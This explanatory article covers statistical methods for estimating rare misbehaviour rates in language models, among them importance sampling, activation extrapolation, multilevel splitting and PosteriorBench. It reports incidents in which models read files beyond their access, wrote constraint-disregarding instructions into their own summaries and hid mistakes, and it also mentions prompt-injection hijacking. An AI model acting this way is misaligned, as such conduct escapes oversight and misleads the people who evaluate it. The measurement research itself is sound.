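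An outside partner found another case when Fable 5.1, in one of thousands of trials, exploited a weakness in the partner's test environment to read files it should not have had access to. If there were 3,000 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540. The partner then searched its older records and found that an earlier model, Fable 5, had done the same thing in the same evaluation. A deviation can therefore go unnoticed in existing data until someone knows what to look for.

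Comparing two models at low rates is even harder. In a test of whether hidden instructions could hijack a model operating a computer, 2 of 2,800 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 5 of 2,800 against Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says this difference can't be distinguished from noise. If both models were equally robust, a split at least this favorable to Fable 5.1 would occur 23% of the time. Detecting a true difference of this size 80% of the time would take about 13,000 attempts per model, and more if attempts within each of the test's 14 scenarios tend to have the same result.

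### Incident counts without a denominator

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a procedure for disclosing misaligned behavior, together with six reports on cases from the previous six months. OpenAI discovered all six during training or evaluation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). The company warned that the reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models", quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

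A rate is a count divided by the number of opportunities, but an incident report usually gives only the count. In one of the six cases, an unreleased model wrote instructions to disregard its normal constraints into the summaries it used to continue its own work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. If it had searched 27,000 summaries, the rate would be 1 in 1,000, and if it had searched 27 million, the rate would be 1 in a million. The count may also overstate the number of independent events, since one altered summary could lead to another in the same piece of work.

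The count also depends on how hard people look and what they decide to publish. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, a Romanian news report, dates the altered summaries to July 18 and their discovery to August 9. With weaker monitoring, there might have been no report. Under the new framework, any employee can flag a case and ask for its disclosure, and technical staff decide. If OpenAI publishes twelve reports in the next six months, the reason could be more misbehavior, more use, better monitoring or a greater willingness to publish. The CDC could interpret 15 reports about RotaShield only because it knew roughly how many doses infants had received and how common the condition was without the vaccine.

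One of the six cases was reported with a rate. According to Mediafax, some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes or misaligned behavior. OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training that model, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. At those rates, about 140 summaries from Sol or 1,100 from Astra give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, so even a small test can find this deviation. The eightfold drop is probably too large to be chance if OpenAI monitored many thousands of summaries. But it shows an improvement in the model only if the monitoring caught the same share of cases both times and the training tasks were similar.

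## Estimating very low rates by reweighted sampling

At a deviation rate of 1 in 10,000, almost all outputs drawn by ordinary sampling show no deviation. *Importance sampling* draws from a different distribution, in which deviations are common, and then weights the results to estimate the original rate.

### How the weights work

Take one fixed input. The model gives output y with probability P(y), and S is the set of outputs that count as deviations. An altered model, in which the deviation is more common, gives the same output with probability Q(y). The deviation rate on this input is

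$$p=\sum_{y\in S}P(y)=\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The second sum only multiplies and divides each term by Q(y), but it is also an average over outputs drawn from the altered model. The evaluator can therefore draw n outputs from that model, give each deviation the weight P(y)/Q(y) and everything else a weight of zero, and take the mean:

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i:\,y_i\in S}\frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}$$

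She gets P(y) and Q(y) by multiplying the probabilities that each model assigns to the output's tokens. An outside evaluator who sees only the output text can't do this.

Suppose an assistant deviates in one of every 10,000 outputs and the altered model deviates in 10% of its outputs. In the simplest case, the altered model makes every deviation 1,000 times more likely, so each one has a weight of 0.001. In 500 samples from the altered model, the evaluator finds about 50 deviations and estimates the assistant's rate as 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. The number of deviations has a standard deviation of 6.7, so the relative error is about 13%. Ordinary sampling would require about 555,000 outputs for the same precision. With 500 ordinary outputs, the evaluator would see no deviations 95% of the time.

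### Uneven weights and missing kinds

Real weights are never this even. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, a benchmark of methods for sampling rare outputs, give the relative variance of the estimate for any altered model. In the notation used here, it is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2}=\frac1n\left[\frac{1}{Q(S)}\sum_{y\in S}\frac{P_S(y)^2}{Q_S(y)}-1\right]$$

where Q(S) is the altered model's deviation rate, and P_S and Q_S are the distributions of outputs among the deviations of the original and altered models. The sum equals 1 if the two models deviate in the same ways and in the same proportions. Otherwise it is larger.

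Suppose the deviation is a false claim of background work. Half of the original assistant's false claims are that a search is still running, and half are that a report will arrive by email. The altered model makes a false claim in 10% of its outputs, as before, but 99% of those claims are about searches. A search claim then has a weight of about 0.0005 and an email claim a weight of 0.05. The relative error with 500 samples rises from 13% to 71%. Getting it back to 13% takes about 14,000 samples, 28 times as many as with even weights but one-fortieth as many as with ordinary sampling.

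The estimate is right on average, but it is usually too low and occasionally far too high, which is a worse problem than the average error suggests. In 61% of tests, the 500 samples contain no email claim, and the estimate comes out at about half the true rate. All the weights in such a sample are equal, so the standard error she calculates is again about 13%, and she cannot tell from the data that half of the deviations are missing. In the other tests, a single email claim adds as much to the estimate as the entire true rate.

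If the altered model never makes email claims, the estimate settles at half the true rate, however many samples she draws. Angell and colleagues therefore require that the altered model can produce every output the original can. Mixing the two models meets this requirement, but a small test can still miss email claims. If half of the samples come from the original model, an email claim appears about once in 40,000 samples, so a test of 500 will almost certainly contain none.

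Reweighting doesn't correct the judge's mistakes either. If the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs, the estimate includes those false flags at their original rate, which is ten times the deviation rate in this example. False flags also make the estimate vary widely from test to test. Harmless outputs are slightly less common in the altered model, so each has a weight of about 1.1, and one false flag among 500 samples adds 22 times the true deviation rate to the estimate. This will happen in about a third of tests. A person can catch the false flags by reading every flagged output, which is easier here than in ordinary sampling because there are only about 50.

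### Rare tokens in small transformers

Wu and Hilton first applied such methods to language models, defining the task as estimating a probability too small to measure by random sampling. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, tiny by current standards. For each of eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, they picked up to 256 tokens that the model very rarely predicted next. The true probabilities of these tokens were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

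To learn those probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran 2^32 random inputs, about 4.3 billion, through each model. They limited each estimation method to about 2^16 model calls, or 65,536. In that many random inputs, a token with a probability of 1 in a million has only a 6% chance of appearing at least once.

Because the models always choose the most probable token, importance sampling here changes the distribution of inputs. One version raises the probability of each input token separately, according to how much it seems to favor the target. The other changes the input in small random steps, so it can find tokens that favor the target only in combination.

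Wu and Hilton compared these with *activation extrapolation*, which can estimate the target's probability without finding an input that produces it. The method runs the model on random inputs and records the activations, the internal numbers from which the model calculates a score for every possible next token. A simple version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then calculates how often the gap would close. A more elaborate version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, enough to include events with a probability near one in a billion.

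The table converts their average squared errors into factors. A factor of 5 means estimates were typically about five times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Extrapolation from a normal distribution | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Extrapolation from recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, each token separately | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
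| Importance sampling, random steps | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did better than extrapolation on all three models. Recombining activations improved with more samples but leveled off while still worse than importance sampling, because the two parts it recombines are uncorrelated but not independent.

These errors are large for such simple models, even after an adjustment that helped every method. Many estimates were zero, which the scoring rule can't handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known probabilities. An evaluator estimating the probability of a real rare event couldn't do this, because they wouldn't have any known probabilities to fit.

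They remain interested in extrapolation despite these results because importance sampling fails whenever the search for inputs fails. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed so that finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible. The probability of that hash is still easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

### Multiplying probabilities through successive levels

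Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested another approach on the same small transformers. *Multilevel splitting* replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. Each sample gets a score s that reaches zero when the event occurs. With rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_K = 0, the probability of the event is

$$P(s\ge 0)=P(s\ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}P(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

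In this case, s is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. Suppose the method starts with 1,000 samples and sets the first level so that half of them reach it. It discards the lower half, replaces it with copies of the upper half, and changes the copies at random without letting them fall below the level. Then it sets the next level the same way. After 30 rounds of halving, it has reached an event with a probability of about 1 in a billion.

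If the samples at each level were independent, 30,000 samples plus the random changes would give a relative error of about 17%. Ordinary sampling would need about 36 billion samples to reach the same error. In practice the copies resemble one another, which makes the error larger.

Parulekar and Liu apply the method to activations rather than inputs, because it is much easier to make small random changes to numbers than to text. They draw the activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, so the result depends on how well that distribution fits in its extreme tail, and some activations that reach the last level may not correspond to any possible input.

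Wu and Hilton score estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, R − ln R − 1, where R is the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu designed a scoring rule that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable setting for how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

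When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. Importance sampling no longer performed best, as it had in Wu and Hilton's comparison. For the rarest tokens, it often found no input that produced the token and returned zero, and this time no fitted curve was used to adjust the zeros. When underestimates were penalized much more than overestimates, recombined activations did better than splitting because their errors are mostly overestimates.

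The best estimator therefore depends on what the estimate is for. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10 million, so a billion uses will produce about 100 deviations. An estimate ten times too low predicts 10, and one ten times too high predicts 1,000. If each deviation could be a catastrophe, a developer would prefer the overestimate. But if she is deciding which of several hundred possible faults to investigate, a method that overestimates the rates of the rarest ones will waste her time.

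Errors in the reference values limit how precisely anyone can rank these methods. At a probability of 1 in a billion, 4.3 billion random inputs produce the target only about four times, so the estimate used as the true probability has a relative error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu find this error small compared with the errors of the methods' estimates, but large enough to affect average scores for the rarest tokens. They also note that all their evidence comes from models with at most four layers, and that nobody has tested whether the results hold for modern models.

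### Harmful answers from larger models

Angell and colleagues moved from single tokens to whole answers. The table covers the two models whose results appeared earlier and three more. For each model, it gives the share of the 313 harmful requests that produced at least one harmful output, before and after repeated sampling.

| Model | One output, most probable tokens | 10,000 random outputs |
|---|---|---|
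| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

They also used these outputs to test importance sampling. For each request, they drew 1,000 outputs from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, and compared the weighted estimate with the plain count from 10,000 ordinary outputs. The two generally agreed. Across their experiments, they report matching the plain counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They got similar results for flattery and invented facts, testing two of the models on 20 leading questions for each behavior, and the advantage was greatest where the behavior was rarest.

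A 10- to 20-fold gain is much smaller than the thousandfold gain in the example with even weights, but deviations were not as rare for many of these requests. If the altered model deviates 10% of the time, perfectly even weights reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of only 11 when the original model deviates at a rate of 1 in 100, and 111 when the rate is 1 in 1,000.

The comparison is convincing for rates of about 1 in 1,000 and above. At those rates, 10,000 ordinary outputs contain ten or more harmful ones, which is enough for a rough check. At 1 in 10,000, where Angell and colleagues say 500 samples are enough, 10,000 ordinary outputs often contain no harmful ones. The comparison leaves out requests for which this happens, which makes the reference values too high for the rarest requests that remain. For example, a request that remains and has a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has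 an average reference value of 1.6 in 10,000.

The method also produces estimates too low to check by counting harmful outputs in ordinary samples. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion, so an evaluator would have to draw about 200 billion ordinary outputs to expect a single harmful one. Such an estimate may be correct, but it may cover only the kinds of harmful answer that the altered model happened to give.

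### A benchmark with a billion responses

Xun and colleagues built PosteriorBench to test directly whether altered models deviate in the same ways as the original. They took 20 short prompts from real conversations and drew 50 million responses to each from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. A simple text rule labeled all one billion responses for seven behaviors, including swearing, Chinese characters and mentions of goblins. From the results they chose 21 tasks. Each task pairs one prompt with one behavior, which occurred in between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 responses to that prompt.

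For each task, a method has to build a sampler that shows the behavior at least 10% of the time. The benchmark counts how many model runs, or *inferences*, this takes, and compares the sampler's examples of the behavior with real ones. The main measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the log of the ratio P_S(y)/Q_S(y) over the original model's own deviations:

$$D=\sum_{y\in S}P_S(y)\,\ln\frac{P_S(y)}{Q_S(y)}$$

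As a rough rule, an accurate estimate of the rate needs about e^D/Q(S) samples, so the cost grows exponentially with D.

Methods that take little compute, such as adding an instruction to the prompt or adjusting the model's activations without training it, barely improved after about 100,000 inferences and remained far from the original model's behavior. In one task, the model explains what "get sandbagged" means, and about 1 in 18,000 ordinary responses contains a swear word, typically in the middle of a definition. A sampler built from a well-chosen prompt swore often, but one of its responses simply insulted the user. Its divergence was 25, so by the rough rule an accurate estimate would take at least 80 billion samples. Ordinary sampling would produce thousands of real examples from a small fraction as many samples.

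Results from fine-tuning the model on real examples kept improving with more inferences, reaching a divergence of about 3 on this task. But fine-tuning overtook the methods that need little compute only after about a million inferences, most of them used to find the examples by ordinary sampling. None of the more sophisticated training methods from earlier work was clearly better for the same amount of compute. Xun and colleagues conclude that no method they tested was both efficient and faithful to the original model.

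They also used the samplers to estimate the rates, with 960 samples each. The prompt-based methods, which take little compute, were off by a factor of 20 to 90 on average. Fine-tuning at its largest budget, about four million inferences, was still off by a factor of four. At that budget, the evaluator doesn't need the estimate, because the typical training set already contained about 1,200 real examples, and dividing that number by the number of responses searched gives the rate to within about 3%. Even for the rarest task, the evaluator would have about 28 examples and a relative error of 19%.

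Importance sampling worked when the sampler was close enough to the original. Among samplers that needed fewer than 960 samples by the rough rule, the median estimate was only 7% too low. The others mostly underestimated the rate, and those further from the original underestimated it more, as in the example of the missing email claims.

These results are hard to reconcile with the good agreement Angell and colleagues found. This may be partly because the outcome depends on the behavior. Altered models of the kind Angell and colleagues used met the 10% requirement on 12 of the 21 tasks and never on the other 9. They always succeeded with swearing and always failed with goblins, even though both groups included very rare cases. Success on one behavior is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on another.

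Choosing the altered model that deviates most often is also a mistake. Xun and colleagues compared ways to choose among prompts on a larger set of 108 tasks, and picking the prompt with the highest deviation rate gave the samplers least like the original model. Mixing up to 16 good prompts covered more of the ways the original model deviates, and blending a sampler with the original model also helped.

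Most of the benchmark uses responses of at most 50 tokens, and longer outputs make the problem harder because the divergence adds up over the tokens. If each token contributed 0.01, the divergence would be 0.5 for a response of 50 tokens and 20 for one of 2,000, and the factor e^D would rise from 1.6 to almost 500 million. On two more complicated behaviors in responses of up to 2,048 tokens, every method did worse than on the main benchmark, although the rates were not especially low, at about 2 and 9 in 10,000. The methods that need little compute also stayed far from the original on two larger models with about 30 billion parameters. Nobody in these studies has tried importance sampling on agent runs of several hours, where ordinary sampling takes the most compute.

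### Behaviors that nobody has observed

An evaluator may want to know the rate of a behavior that has never appeared in ordinary sampling. She can't use the most faithful method in the benchmark, because it learns from real examples and she has none. She can still use an altered model that takes little compute, but without real examples she can't check whether it deviates the way the original would.

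This method gives her good evidence for a lower bound on the rate. The weights are never negative, and their long-run average can't exceed the true rate, even if the altered model misses some kinds of deviation. By the same reasoning as with the $20 bet, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being more than 20 times too high. If fresh samples from an altered model give an estimate of 1 in 10 million, she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 1 in 200 million, provided that the flagged outputs really are deviations.

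Such reasoning doesn't give an upper bound. If she also has 30,000 clean ordinary transcripts for the same input, the rule of three still puts the upper limit at 1 in 10,000. The low estimate from the altered model doesn't justify reducing that limit. Neither does an altered model that never shows the behavior, since the alteration may have failed to elicit it.

These methods apply to outputs for a fixed input. If the deviation depends on a trigger, she also has to make the trigger more common by finding inputs that contain it or come close. Multilevel splitting can help find them only if the score rises as inputs get closer to the trigger. If the trigger works like a password, an input with one wrong character may score no higher than any other, so there are no intermediate levels to use. And if she hasn't thought of the behavior, she can't define the set S that the sampling is supposed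 to make more common.
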